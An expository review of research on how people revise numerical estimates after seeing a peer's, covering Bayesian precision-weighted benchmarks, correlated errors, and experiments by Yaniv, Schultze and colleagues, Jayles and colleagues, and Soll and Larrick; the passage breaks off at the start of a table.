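# How people revise their estimates after seeing a peer's opinion: Bayesian models and laboratory tests

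## The estimation task and what Bayes' rule predicts

Psychologists use the term advice taking for how people revise their own opinion after hearing someone else's. In the usual experiment, someone estimates a number, sees another person's estimate of the same number, and may then revise their own. Statisticians and economists have used Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how far that person should revise the estimate to be as accurate as possible. The experiments compare people's actual revisions with those Bayes' rule predicts.

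*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives a sample trial. A student at a computer is asked what year the Suez Canal opened, and types 1905. After she has answered fifteen such questions, the computer goes through them again. When it returns to the canal question, it shows her own answer and that of an "advisor K", who said 1830, and she types a final answer. K is another student, whose answer the computer drew at random from a pool of fifty that Yaniv had collected earlier. The canal opened in 1869, but she isn't told this. She does know that she earns one Israeli shekel for every final answer with a smaller than average error, so she has a reason to use K's answer as well as she can.

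Researchers call this set-up the judge-advisor system, a term they usually credit to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. The "judge" is the participant who has to answer, and the "advisor" is the peer. Each trial yields an initial estimate, the peer's estimate and a final estimate. Experimenters often, but not always, pay participants for accuracy. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, describes this payment as an optional part of the task.

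Almost everyone in the field measures the response in the same way, as the share of the gap that the participant closes:

weight on the peer = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (peer's estimate − initial estimate)

If the student settles on 1890, she has moved 15 of the 75 years towards K's estimate, a weight of 0.2. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 1905 and 1 if she adopted 1830. It is undefined when the peer's estimate equals the participant's own, and it is hard to interpret when the final estimate falls outside the range between the two earlier ones, though Yaniv found it within that range in over 95% of cases.

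In hindsight, the student should have given K a weight of 0.48, which would have put her at exactly 1869. She could not have known this when she answered, so a fair benchmark uses only the information she had then. The most useful information she could have had was some idea of how large her own errors and K's usually are.

### Two independent estimates

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the benchmark for the simplest case. The true value is θ. The participant's estimate is x, and her errors have a standard deviation of s. The peer's estimate is y, and the peer's errors have a standard deviation of t. The derivation assumes that both people are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero; that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve); and that the two errors are independent, so knowing one would not help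 to guess the other.

For any candidate value of θ, the probability density of the pair of estimates is then the product of two bell curves, proportional to

exp[ −(x − θ)²/2s² − (y − θ)²/2t² ]

The best estimate is the θ that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (x − θ)/s² + (y − θ)/t² = 0, and solving for θ gives

revised estimate = (x/s² + y/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

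The quantity 1/s² is the precision of the participant's estimate, and 1/t² that of the peer's. So the revised estimate is an average in which each number counts in proportion to its precision. The same thing in terms of movement is x + w(y − x), with

w = s² / (s² + t²)

The weight on the peer's estimate is one's own error variance divided by the sum of both error variances. A Bayesian whose only information about θ is the two estimates reaches the same revised estimate, as does one who treats her initial estimate as her prior belief and the peer's as new evidence. Precisions add, so the revised estimate has precision 1/s² + 1/t².

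Suppose the participant's estimate is 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the peer's is 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The variances are 100 and 400, so the weight on the peer is 100/500, or 0.2. She should move a fifth of the way toward the peer's estimate, from 60 to 68. The precisions are 0.01 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.0125, so her revised estimate has a variance of 80 and a standard deviation of about 8.9. This is slightly more accurate than her original estimate, even though the peer's standard deviation is twice hers.

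A participant can give the peer's estimate a weight far from the correct one and still get most of the benefit. With a weight of 0.1, half the correct value, her standard deviation is 9.2 instead of 8.9, a difference she would never notice. Too much weight can remove the benefit, however. At 0.4 her standard deviation is back to 10, the same as if she had ignored the peer, and at 0.5 it is 11.2, so averaging the two estimates is worse than keeping her own. Bednarik and Schultze show that, in general, averaging beats keeping one's own estimate only while the peer's error variance is less than three times one's own. Their formulas also cover a participant who misjudges her own accuracy. If she is exactly as good as the peer but believes that his error variance is three times hers, she gives his estimate a weight of 0.25 when 0.5 is correct. Her error variance then falls by 37.5%, three quarters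 of the possible 50% reduction.

Once the participant has both estimates, her belief about θ is a symmetric bell curve, and its centre is her best answer whether the experimenter penalises squared or absolute error. The best answer changes if the experimenter penalises overestimates more than underestimates. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of half a century of work on merging forecasts, describes a result by Elliott and Timmermann that the best weights depend strongly on such asymmetric penalties and on skewed errors.

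### Four predictions

The formula implies four predictions about behaviour that an experiment can test. In the table, the two estimates stay at 60 and 100, and only the standard deviations change.

| Own standard deviation | Peer's standard deviation | Weight on the peer | Revised estimate | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 80 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 68 | 8.9 |
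| 10 | 40 | 0.06 | 62 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 80 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 92 | 8.9 |

When s and t are equal, the weight is 0.5, so the two people should average their estimates, however good or bad they are. Researchers have tested this prediction most because it requires so little information. If the experimenter draws participant and peer from the same population and says nothing about either, the participant has no reason to think she is the better of the two. Some participants are better than their peers and should move less. But under the formula, the weight A should give B and the weight B should give A sum to one, so the correct weights average 0.5 over many random pairs, whatever the spread of ability. An average well below 0.5, which Yaniv's students showed, is a sign of egocentric discounting, meaning that people give a peer's opinion less weight than the peer's accuracy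 warrants.

The weight on the peer's estimate should also rise with the participant's own uncertainty. If the peer's standard deviation is 20, doubling the participant's from 10 to 20 raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.5. To test this, experimenters usually ask participants how uncertain they are. Yaniv had each student add a range of dates that she was 95% sure contained the true one. On a bell curve, such a range spans nearly four standard deviations, so a range of 1865 to 1945 implies a standard deviation of about 20 years. This measures the student's confidence, and her actual errors may be much larger.

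A more precise peer, by contrast, gets a larger weight. The weight depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations, so it is the same in the first and fourth rows of the table, even though both standard deviations are twice as large in the fourth.

The last prediction is that the weight w does not depend on how far apart the two estimates are, because neither x nor y appears in its formula. A participant with a weight of 0.2 should move 8 units towards a peer who says 100 and 28 units towards a peer who says 200, a fifth of the gap each time. Her new standard deviation is 8.9 in both cases, and would be 8.9 even if the peer's estimate matched hers exactly, so agreement makes her no more certain than disagreement does.

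The prediction that a peer's opinion gets the same weight however far it is from one's own sounds absurd because it assumes that both precisions are known. If s is 10 and t is 20, the gap between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of about 22. A gap of 40 is not unusual, but a gap of 140 is more than six standard deviations and practically never happens. A sensible person who met one would stop believing the figure of 20 for the peer, or the figure of 10 for herself. When the peer's reliability is in doubt, a Bayesian can have good reason to give distant opinions less weight.

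### Errors that two people share

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. If two students guessing the date of the Suez Canal went to similar schools, they may half-remember the same facts and so tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Let r be the correlation between the two errors. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the variance of a mixture of two unbiased estimates, which in the notation used here is

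(1 − w)²s² + w²t² + 2w(1 − w)rst

Choosing w to make this as small as possible gives the general formula for the weight on the peer:

w = (s² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst)

When r is zero, this formula reduces to the earlier one. Bates and Granger found the minimum-variance weights for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to Wang and colleagues, and Newbold and Granger extended the method to any number of forecasts in 1974. To find the weights for more than two estimates, one inverts the matrix of error variances and covariances, sums each row of the inverse, and scales the sums so that they total one.

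The next table applies the formula to a pair of equals and to the unequal pair of the worked example.

| Error correlation | Equals (10 and 10): weight on the peer | New standard deviation | Unequal (10 and 20): weight on the peer | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 0.20 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.9 | 0.125 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 8.7 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 9.5 | −0.33 | 8.9 |

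When two people are equally accurate, each should give the other's estimate a weight of 0.5, for any correlation r below one between their errors. But a positive correlation reduces the gain in certainty, so with a correlation of 0.5 the two estimates together are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, prove more generally that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent sources. A researcher testing whether peers average their estimates can therefore ignore shared errors, but one testing whether people become as much more certain as they should must account for them.

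When the two people differ in accuracy, correlation between their errors changes the weight the participant should give the peer's estimate. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 lowers that weight from 0.2 to zero. With standard deviations of 10 and 20, this correlation makes the peer's estimate statistically equivalent to the participant's own estimate with extra noise added. It gives her no new information, so she should stay at 60.

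When the correlation is above 0.5, the weight on the peer's estimate turns negative. At a correlation of 0.8 it is −0.33, and the participant who said 60 and hears 100 should move down to about 47. The peer tends to err in the same direction as she does, but by more. When she is 10 too high, he is on average 16 too high. If his estimate is far above hers, hers is probably too high as well, so she should lower it. Claeskens and colleagues state that the weights stay between zero and one only if the correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 10/20.

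Hardly anyone would move away from an honest peer because of this argument, and there is a practical reason not to. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, applied the full formula to forecasts of American gross national product from four econometric models between 1971 and 1982, estimating the variances and correlations from the previous twenty forecasts. For nominal growth one quarter ahead, the mean squared error was 25.3, against 18.2 for a plain average of the four and 18.4 for a version that treated the errors as independent. When errors are highly correlated, the weights are extremely sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated correlations. Claeskens and colleagues show that plain averaging so often wins because estimating weights from data introduces variance into the combined forecast that equal weights do not.

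The same lesson applies to a student who gets one number from a stranger. She has no record of past errors from which to estimate K's precision, let alone how his errors correlate with hers. Bednarik and Schultze similarly find that, with advice from a single person, weighting by ability beats averaging when the two people clearly differ in ability and the participant has a rough idea of how much. Otherwise, averaging works better.

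### Where the rule comes from

The rule grew out of decision analysis. In the 1960s and 1970s, managers who wanted to apply Bayesian methods but knew little about the matter at hand had to get the probabilities from experts, and the experts disagreed. In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968), Winkler described several ways to merge the experts' probability distributions into one, including mathematical formulas.

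*Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) treats an expert's opinion as evidence. The decision maker writes down what she knows about the expert, then applies Bayes' rule to what he says, as she would to an instrument reading. *Combining Expert Judgments* (Morris, 1977) proves that if a single expert is calibrated, meaning that his stated probabilities match how often he turns out right, she should multiply his probability distribution by her own and rescale the product so that it sums to one. For example, if her distribution is a bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and his is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the result is a bell curve centred on 68 with a standard deviation of 8.9. The precision-weighted average is Morris's rule for the special case of normal beliefs. If the peer is uncalibrated, stating a standard deviation of 20 when his errors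 have one of 40, the participant has to correct his distribution before multiplying, and the weight on his estimate drops from 0.2 to 0.06.

Winkler added dependence between sources in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981). The model is manageable when errors are normal, and the combined distribution is quite sensitive to how strongly the sources depend on one another.

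The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simpler, related model in 1974. As Wolitzky (2022) presents it in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, every member of a network repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions, using weights that never change. DeGroot studied whether the group reaches a consensus and, if so, at what value. For one exchange between two people, his rule and the Bayesian one can give the same result, since a participant can use 0.2 as her constant weight. The two rules differ when the exchange continues. Suppose two equally accurate people start at 60 and 100, and the one at 100 keeps repeating his estimate. If the other person is Bayesian, she moves to 80 and stays there, because a repeated number contains no new evidence. If she follows DeGroot's rule with a weight of 0.5, she moves to 80, then 90, then 95. DeMarzo,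 Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, treat this failure to allow for repetition as a description of real people, and they show that it gives well-connected members of a group more influence than their accuracy justifies.

### A benchmark and a fitted model

Researchers use the same equation in two ways that are easy to confuse. Bednarik and Schultze use it as a benchmark that participants can fall short of. They insist that the best weight must be set in advance from the actual sizes of the errors, not calculated afterwards from the outcomes.

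Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use Bayes' rule to describe how people combine advice, whether or not that is the best way to do it. They need this description to work out what an adviser should recommend to someone who may also consult an AI assistant. Their model is the normal model above, except that the precisions are those the decision maker perceives. In their experiment, 69 people forecast figures for a city government, saw recommendations, and forecast again. In rounds with recommendations from two AI sources, the fitted rule put roughly a third of the weight on the participant's initial forecast. Under the model, this means that participants treated the two sources together as about twice as precise as themselves. The fitted weights don't show whether the sources were in fact that precise.

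The fitted version can explain almost any single weight, and this weakness matters for the experiments. Any weight between zero and one is correct for some belief about the peer. Dividing one minus the weight by the weight gives the ratio of the peer's error variance to one's own that this belief implies. The student who moved from 1905 to 1890 gave K a weight of 0.2, so the ratio is 4, and her revision follows Bayes' rule if she thinks K's errors are typically twice as large as hers. We can't tell from this weight alone whether she misused good information or correctly applied a low opinion of K.

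An experimenter can tell these apart in two ways. One is to measure how accurate the two people really are, as the benchmark requires, and check whether the student's low opinion of K is justified. The other is to change the precision of her own information while her belief about K stays fixed. If the experimenter makes her information worse, so that her standard deviation doubles, the ratio falls from 4 to 1 and Bayes' rule predicts that her weight on K will rise from 0.2 to 0.5. This prediction can turn out to be wrong, even though the model fitted her first answer by construction.

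## Yaniv's experiments: how far people move, and how distance changes it

In the early experiments on advice taking, people moved about a quarter of the way towards the peer's estimate. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave participants low, medium or high levels of training on a cue-learning task, in which people learn from feedback to predict a quantity from a few clues. In a later test session without feedback, they offered participants advice from peers with differing levels of experience. Yaniv reports that participants shifted their estimates 20 to 30% of the way towards the advice.

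Participants moved further towards peers who had more experience than they did, and how much further depended on the difference in experience, as the precision formula predicts. Experienced participants also moved a little towards novices. Harvey and Fischer attributed this to a reluctance to reject help altogether, but the formula also gives a novice a little weight. Experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which is harder to reconcile with the formula because the weight that minimizes error doesn't depend on how important the judgment is. Harvey and Fischer concluded that people want to share responsibility when a mistake would be serious.

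Researchers usually take the term egocentric discounting from Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). Three of its studies measured how much weight people gave a peer's estimates, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for advice. The first study resembled the Suez Canal trial, except that the computer showed the correct answer after each final estimate, so participants could keep track of the peer's accuracy and their own. They still discounted the peer's estimates. Participants could tell good advice from poor, but gave both too little weight. They also formed opinions of a peer quickly, and a peer could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

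Yaniv's 2004 experiments left out the feedback. In the first study, the one with the canal question, 30 undergraduates took part for course credit or a flat 12 shekels and could earn up to 15 more for accuracy. Their mean weight on the peer was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had an average below 0.5. The peers' estimates were more accurate than the participants' own initial estimates, missing the true date by 49.6 years on average compared with 56.1. If these average errors stand in for the standard deviations s and t, the formula gives the peer a weight of 0.56, about twice what the students gave.

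Yaniv split the students at their median initial error to see whether people who know less listen more. The next table adds the weight the formula gives for each half, calculated as before.

| Half of the students | Initial error (years) | Weight on the peer | Weight from the formula | Final error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better informed | 46.3 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 38.9 |
| Less informed | 66.0 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 50.7 |

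The less informed students gave the peer more weight, so they had some idea of how little they knew. But both halves gave the peer roughly 0.3 less weight than the formula recommends. The gap between 0.47 and 0.64 is probably too wide, because Yaniv sorted the students by their errors on the same fifteen questions, and some of the better half had just made lucky guesses.

Even so, the students' average error fell by a fifth, from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each trial. These weights averaged 0.44, which is 0.17 more than the students gave. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut the final errors only to 37.8 and 48.1 years, a gain too small to be statistically significant. The 0.44 depends on hindsight, so it isn't a fair benchmark, but the result supports the formula's prediction that too low a weight reduces accuracy only slightly.

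Few trials had a weight close to the mean of 0.27. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of the 450 trials, between 0.4 and 0.6 in 20%, and 0.7 or more in 22%. The paper *Seeking advice* reports that the most consistent finding in the field is that people give too little weight to others' opinions, and that they combine their own estimate with the other person's in only some cases.

### The pooled figures

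Bailey and colleagues found a higher average shift than these early studies did. Across 346 measurements from 53 articles, people moved 39% of the way towards the peer's estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 42%. Bailey and colleagues could not include three of Yaniv and Kleinberger's four studies because they lacked the data.

The experimenter's description of the peer made the most difference. People moved 32% of the way to the peer's estimate when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. Yaniv's students, who knew their peers only by a letter, belong in the neutral group, but they moved 27%, ten points below its average. Bailey and colleagues treat the low and neutral figures as the same, and suggest that people fear bad advice from an average peer more than they value good advice from one. But the difference was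 statistically significant in their model with several predictors (p = 0.037), so people may well distinguish a poor peer from an unknown one, if only slightly.

The weight of 0.48 that people give an expert may be too low, even though it is close to the 0.5 that is right between equals. If the expert's standard deviation is half the participant's, his opinion should get a weight of 0.8, and 0.48 would then fall further below the right weight than the 0.37 that people give a stranger. We can't tell from the meta-analysis whether this happens, because the peers' actual accuracy was available for only 35% of the measurements.

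Some of the averages are probably too high. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, as studies with low weights seemed to be missing from the literature. When they adjusted statistically for the missing studies, the three figures fell to 29%, 36% and 41%. Discounting did not vary with participants' age, gender or the individualism of their culture, though only two studies had participants under 18 and only one had participants over 65. Payment for accuracy had no effect of its own once the model included other features of the studies, so a lack of effort is an unlikely cause of the discounting.

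One result fits the prediction that people who are less certain should move further. When peers were described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the peers' opinions on questions with a single correct answer, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts and ratings of a service. Bailey and colleagues offer uncertainty as one explanation. Another is that other people's views are part of the answer to a question of opinion.

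### Near, intermediate and far

Under the simple formula, the weight on the peer's opinion is the same at any distance. Yaniv expected the weight to fall as distance grew, based on research on persuasion. In a 1966 experiment by Bochner and Insko, people read a message recommending between zero and eight hours of sleep a night. The further the recommendation was from the seven or eight hours that most people favoured, the smaller the fraction of the gap that readers closed.

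Yaniv's second study had 48 participants and 24 questions about dates. For each question, the computer ranked 120 estimates from earlier participants by how far they were from the new participant's initial estimate. It then showed the participant the estimate at the 20th, 55th or 90th percentile. In the third study, with 76 participants, the computer made up the peer's estimate by adding years to the participant's own estimate or subtracting years from it.

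| | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2: average distance (years)** | 24 | 50 | 94 |
| Weight, better informed half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Weight, less informed half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| **Study 3: distance (years)** | 15–20 | 40–45 | 70–75 |
| Weight, better informed half | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Weight, less informed half | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The better informed participants gave less weight to peers whose estimates were far from their own in both studies, while the less informed did so only in the third. After seeing the data, Yaniv suggested that people who know the period have learned that their first guess is usually close, so they attribute a large gap to the peer's error, whereas people who know little suspect that their own estimate may be wrong. A Bayesian who was unsure how reliable the peer was would reason in a similar way.

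People can move further towards a distant estimate than a near one even if they cover a smaller fraction of the gap. In the second study, the better informed participants shifted by roughly 8 years towards a near peer estimate and 16 years towards a far one, based on multiplying average weight by average distance.

The participants' average error fell from 50.1 to 40.2 years in the study with real estimates, but only from 65.6 to 63.4 in the study with invented ones, which is not a significant change. This is expected, because the computer made the invented estimates by shifting the participant's own, away from the truth as often as towards it, so they added no information about the date.

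Participants gave more weight to the invented estimates that happened to point towards the truth. At the intermediate distance, the better informed half gave these a weight of 0.33, against 0.23 for estimates pointing away from the truth. Yaniv suggests that they could recall more information supporting the helpful estimates. If so, a participant's initial estimate doesn't express everything she knows. In the normal model, her knowledge consists only of that estimate and an uncertainty that is the same in both directions.

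### Peers who are very close

Yaniv's three distance categories are too few to show the shape of a curve. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, pointed out that his design could not have detected any rise or fall within the near category. They ran six experiments in which the computer moved the participant's own estimate up or down by a set amount and presented the result as a peer's estimate.

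| Experiment | Participants | Quantity to estimate | Distance of the peer | What else varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | Distance between two EU capitals | 5–75% of own estimate | |
| 2 | 31 | Calories in a food | 5–75% | |
| 3 | 39 | Distance between two EU capitals | 5–150% | Peer supposedly ranked 7th or 78th of 100 |
| 4 | 104 | Distance between two EU capitals | 5–140% in small steps, or only 20, 55, 90 and 125% | Peer's rank, as in 3 |
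| 5 | 45 | Dates in German history since 1800 | 0.05–1.5 times the typical error on that question | |
| 6 | 98 | Calories in a food | 5–150% | Half the participants rated how similar the two estimates were |

In all six, the weight on the peer rose steeply at first and then levelled off or slowly declined. The curve fitted to Experiment 1 gives a weight of about 0.14 when the peer's estimate is 5% away and about 0.35 when it is 50% away. The low weight for near peers came mostly from participants not changing their estimates at all. When the peer was as close as the experiment allowed, participants kept their initial estimate in about 80% of trials. At moderate distances, this share levelled off at 20% for the peer ranked 7th and nearly 40% for the peer ranked 78th in Experiment 3, and at about 40% in Experiment 5.

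Experiments 4 and 5 tested whether Yaniv had not seen the rise because people react differently when distances come in a few distinct sizes, or because dates are special. Neither factor turned out to matter. The fitted curve in Experiment 5 gives a weight of about 0.12 to a peer whose estimate is 5% of a typical error away and about 0.33 at 50%, where the curve flattens. The near peers in Yaniv's second study were 24 years away, about half the participants' typical error of 50 years, so they were already past the steep part of the curve.

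Schultze and colleagues used the absolute size of the shift to choose between two explanations. Social judgment theory, the account of persuasion that Yaniv had drawn on, predicts that the shift grows with distance up to a point and then shrinks, because people dismiss a message too far from their own view. The decline in weight that Yaniv found can produce this pattern. If the weight at distance d is w = a − bd, the shift is ad − bd², which rises and then falls. The other explanation treats the peer's estimate as a stimulus whose effect is stronger the further it is from the person's own estimate, so the shift keeps growing with distance, perhaps more and more slowly.

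In every experiment, participants shifted more as the peer's estimate got further from their own, even when it was two and a half times their own. In Experiment 2 the shift grew linearly, by about 3 points for every extra 10 points of distance. The Bayesian formula also predicts a straight line, passing through zero, when both precisions are known. Except when they ignored peers whose estimates were close to their own, participants in these experiments gave the peer's estimate a roughly constant weight of about a third, which is too low.

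Ignoring a peer whose estimate is close to one's own makes little difference to accuracy. A participant who says 1,000 kilometres and hears 1,050 should move to 1,025 if the peer is her equal, but those 25 kilometres hardly matter on a question where people commonly miss by hundreds. Schultze and colleagues suppose that people treat any estimate within a certain range of their own as practically the same number. Rounding may also contribute. Most of their participants answered in round figures, and someone who thinks in tens and hears 210 after saying 200 has no number in between to move to.

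Near peers did affect confidence, which participants rated from 1 to 7 before and after seeing the peer's estimate. Confidence rose most when the two estimates were close, and in Experiment 1 the gain had disappeared by the time the peer's estimate was 35 to 40% away. The simple formula predicts the same gain in certainty at every distance, but people took agreement as a sign that they were right. That is reasonable, up to a point, for someone unsure of her own accuracy, but people tend to be overconfident to begin with. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* varied the peer's quality and measured how closely the peer's opinion matched the participant's first opinion. It found that advice reduced overconfidence in some circumstances and made it worse in others.

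### A weight that rises with distance

Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, found that people gave more weight to others' estimates the further those estimates were from their own. Participants in France answered 29 questions about quantities such as populations, astronomical quantities and the number of objects in a picture, giving 5,394 pairs of initial and final estimates. The questions were so hard that the answers ranged over several orders of magnitude. Between their two estimates, participants saw the geometric mean of the last one or three answers in the sequence. Without telling them, the experimenters had added artificial participants, who always gave the true value and made up between 0% and 80% of the sequence.

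Jayles and colleagues measured the weight on the logarithms of the estimates and found a median of 0.34, close to the pooled figure for neutral peers. The weight increased with distance up to about 2.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 300. As the distance grew, fewer people kept their initial estimate and more people compromised, while the share who adopted the number they saw did not change. A second experiment in Japan found the same pattern.

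Both teams found that people are most likely to keep their own estimate when the peer's is close to it. They disagree about what happens when the estimates are further apart, and part of the disagreement comes from the scale used to measure movement. Suppose a participant always moves to the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, a weight of 0.5 at every distance. If she says 1 million and the peer says 100 million, she ends at 10 million. On the ordinary scale she has moved 9 million out of 99 million, a weight of 0.09. In general, if the peer's estimate is k times her own and her logarithmic weight is S, her ordinary weight is (kˢ − 1)/(k − 1).

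| Peer's estimate as a multiple of one's own | Weight on the logarithmic scale | Weight on the ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

When the peer's estimate is above her own, the ordinary weight falls with distance even if her logarithmic weight stays the same. It can fall even while her logarithmic weight rises: if that weight were 0.3 for a peer at twice her estimate and 0.5 for one at a hundred times it, the ordinary weights would be 0.23 and 0.09. When the peer's estimate is below her own, a constant logarithmic weight makes the ordinary weight rise with distance. In Schultze and colleagues' experiments on city distances and calories, the invented peers more than 75% away were all on the high side. A participant who always moved to the logarithmic midpoint would show an ordinary weight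 of 0.49 for a peer 5% higher and 0.39 for one 150% higher, so some of the slow decline at large distances may be an effect of the scale.

The two teams also sampled different ranges. Even in the experiments that went out to 150%, the peer's estimate was between a quarter and two and a half times the participant's own, less than one order of magnitude in either direction. Jayles and colleagues' line continues well beyond that. The same gap also means different things in the two tasks. A participant who has little idea how many stars a galaxy contains won't find it strange that others differ from her by a factor of ten, whereas a student who knows that the Suez Canal was built in the nineteenth century will distrust a peer who says 1720. In Yaniv's second study, the less informed participants did not discount distant estimates, so they behaved more like the people in the French experiment.

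The most important difference may be that Yaniv and Schultze and colleagues assigned the distances at random. In the French experiment, the distance depended on how wrong the participant was, especially in the sequences with many artificial participants who gave the true value. Participants far from the number they saw often knew little about the question, and Yaniv's comparison of the two halves showed that such people give others more weight. The weight may therefore have risen with distance partly because the more distant participants were less well informed. In some conditions, participants also saw an average of other people's answers, which may deserve more trust than a single peer's answer.

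### Dividing by a small number

Everyone in this dispute measures the response as a ratio, which becomes unreliable when its denominator, the distance to the peer's estimate, is small. Suppose a participant's second answer always differs a little from what her weight implies, because she rounds or has second thoughts, and this difference has a standard deviation of 5 years. Dividing by the distance gives an error in the weight of 5/75, or 0.07, when the peer is 75 years away. When the peer is 5 years away, the error is 5/5, or 1, which is as large as the whole range from no change to full adoption. In the French data, the ratio ran from −30 to 200.

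Most researchers truncate such values, as Schultze and colleagues did, setting weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. This discards real behaviour, because some people move away from the peer's estimate and others overshoot it. Jayles and colleagues found that neither group was negligible, especially the people who overshot. Bailey and colleagues add that counting moves away from the peer as 0 raises the average weight.

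Truncation can also make weight appear to fall with distance when it doesn't. Suppose a participant's true weight is 0.2 at every distance, and her final estimates vary randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 years. After truncation, her average weight is 0.20 for peers 75 years away, 0.26 for peers 15 years away and 0.39 for peers 5 years away. This bias raises the weights of near peers, which is the pattern Yaniv found, so it cannot explain the low weights that Schultze and colleagues found for them. The bias is probably small in Yaniv's data, because his participants' final estimates rarely fell outside the range between their initial estimate and the peer's, as they would if random variation were large.

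Rebholz, Biella and Hütter, in *Reassessing selected wisdom of crowds findings by process-consistent statistical modeling*, object to the ratio on more general grounds. It mixes what the participant produces, her final estimate, with what the experimenter supplies, the peer's. They propose to predict the first from the second by regression instead. In the simplest version,

final estimate = c + u × (initial estimate) + w × (peer's estimate) + error

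and the fitted coefficient w is the weight on the peer. The regression is a mixed-effects one, which means that it estimates an average value for each coefficient and also lets each participant have her own. Participants do differ in a stable way. Jayles and colleagues sorted people by their responses to the first 24 questions and looked at the remaining five. Among the quarter who had moved least, keeping was about seven times as common as adopting, but less than twice as common among the quarter who had moved furthest.

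It is easy to see why this treats small distances better. Let d be the distance on a trial and m the participant's movement, and fit m = w × d by least squares. The solution is

w = Σdm / Σd²

Since m is d times the ratio on that trial, this is an average of the ratios weighted by d². A trial with a gap of 75 years counts 225 times as much as one with a gap of 5, so the extreme ratios that tiny gaps produce have little influence and don't need to be truncated. To test whether the weight changes with distance, the researcher adds a term that lets w vary with d. Rebholz and colleagues used their method to reanalyse the relation between weight and distance, along with other published findings.

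Researchers must choose the unit for a regression. On questions like those in the French experiment, a few enormous answers would dominate a regression on the raw estimates, so researchers have to use logarithms, and the slope with distance may depend on that choice. A better estimate of the average weight also doesn't show how many people moved that far. A w of 0.3 could come from participants who all moved 30% of the way to the peer's estimate, or from a group in which 70% kept their initial estimate and 30% adopted the peer's.

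## Soll and Larrick's experiments: keeping, averaging or adopting

Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that even a single participant can give a peer's estimates an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. She could keep her initial estimate on 70% of the questions and adopt the peer's on the other 30%.

A participant who always either keeps her own estimate or adopts the peer's also differs in accuracy from one who always moves 30% of the way toward the peer's. Suppose the two people's errors are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Always moving 30% of the way gives a mean squared error of 0.7² × 100 + 0.3² × 100 = 58, compared with 100 for ignoring the peer and 50 for averaging. The participant who keeps or adopts always ends up with one person's unaided estimate, so her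 mean squared error stays at 100 unless she can tell which estimate is better.

Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for revising judgment*, looked at the whole distribution of weights that participants gave to a peer's estimate. Participants estimated quantities such as the average salary of a business school's graduates, without hearing the right answer after each question. The weights clustered at 0 (keeping their own estimate), 0.5 (averaging) and 1 (adopting the peer's). Across four experiments, participants chose one of the two estimates, usually their own, in close to half the trials. They averaged the two in about 20%, and in the remaining 30% or so they moved some other fraction of the way. Averaging was more effective than choosing, and in most cases participants who averaged often were more accurate than those who chose often.

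### When choosing beats averaging

Choosing one estimate can work better than averaging when the participant can tell who is the better judge, when that judge is much better than the other, and when their errors overlap so much that averaging cancels little. Soll and Larrick put these conditions into their PAR model, which stands for probability, accuracy and redundancy.

A small example shows how demanding the conditions are. Let the better judge have a standard deviation of 10 and the worse judge one of t, with a correlation of r between their errors. Averaging gives a mean squared error of (100 + t² + 20rt)/4. Someone who picks the better judge with probability q, and the worse one otherwise, gets 100q + t²(1 − q). The table shows how large q must be before choosing wins. (Soll and Larrick worked with absolute errors, which changes the numbers but not the general pattern.)

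| Worse judge's standard deviation | Error of averaging, r = 0 | Choosing wins if q is above | Error of averaging, r = 0.5 | Choosing wins if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
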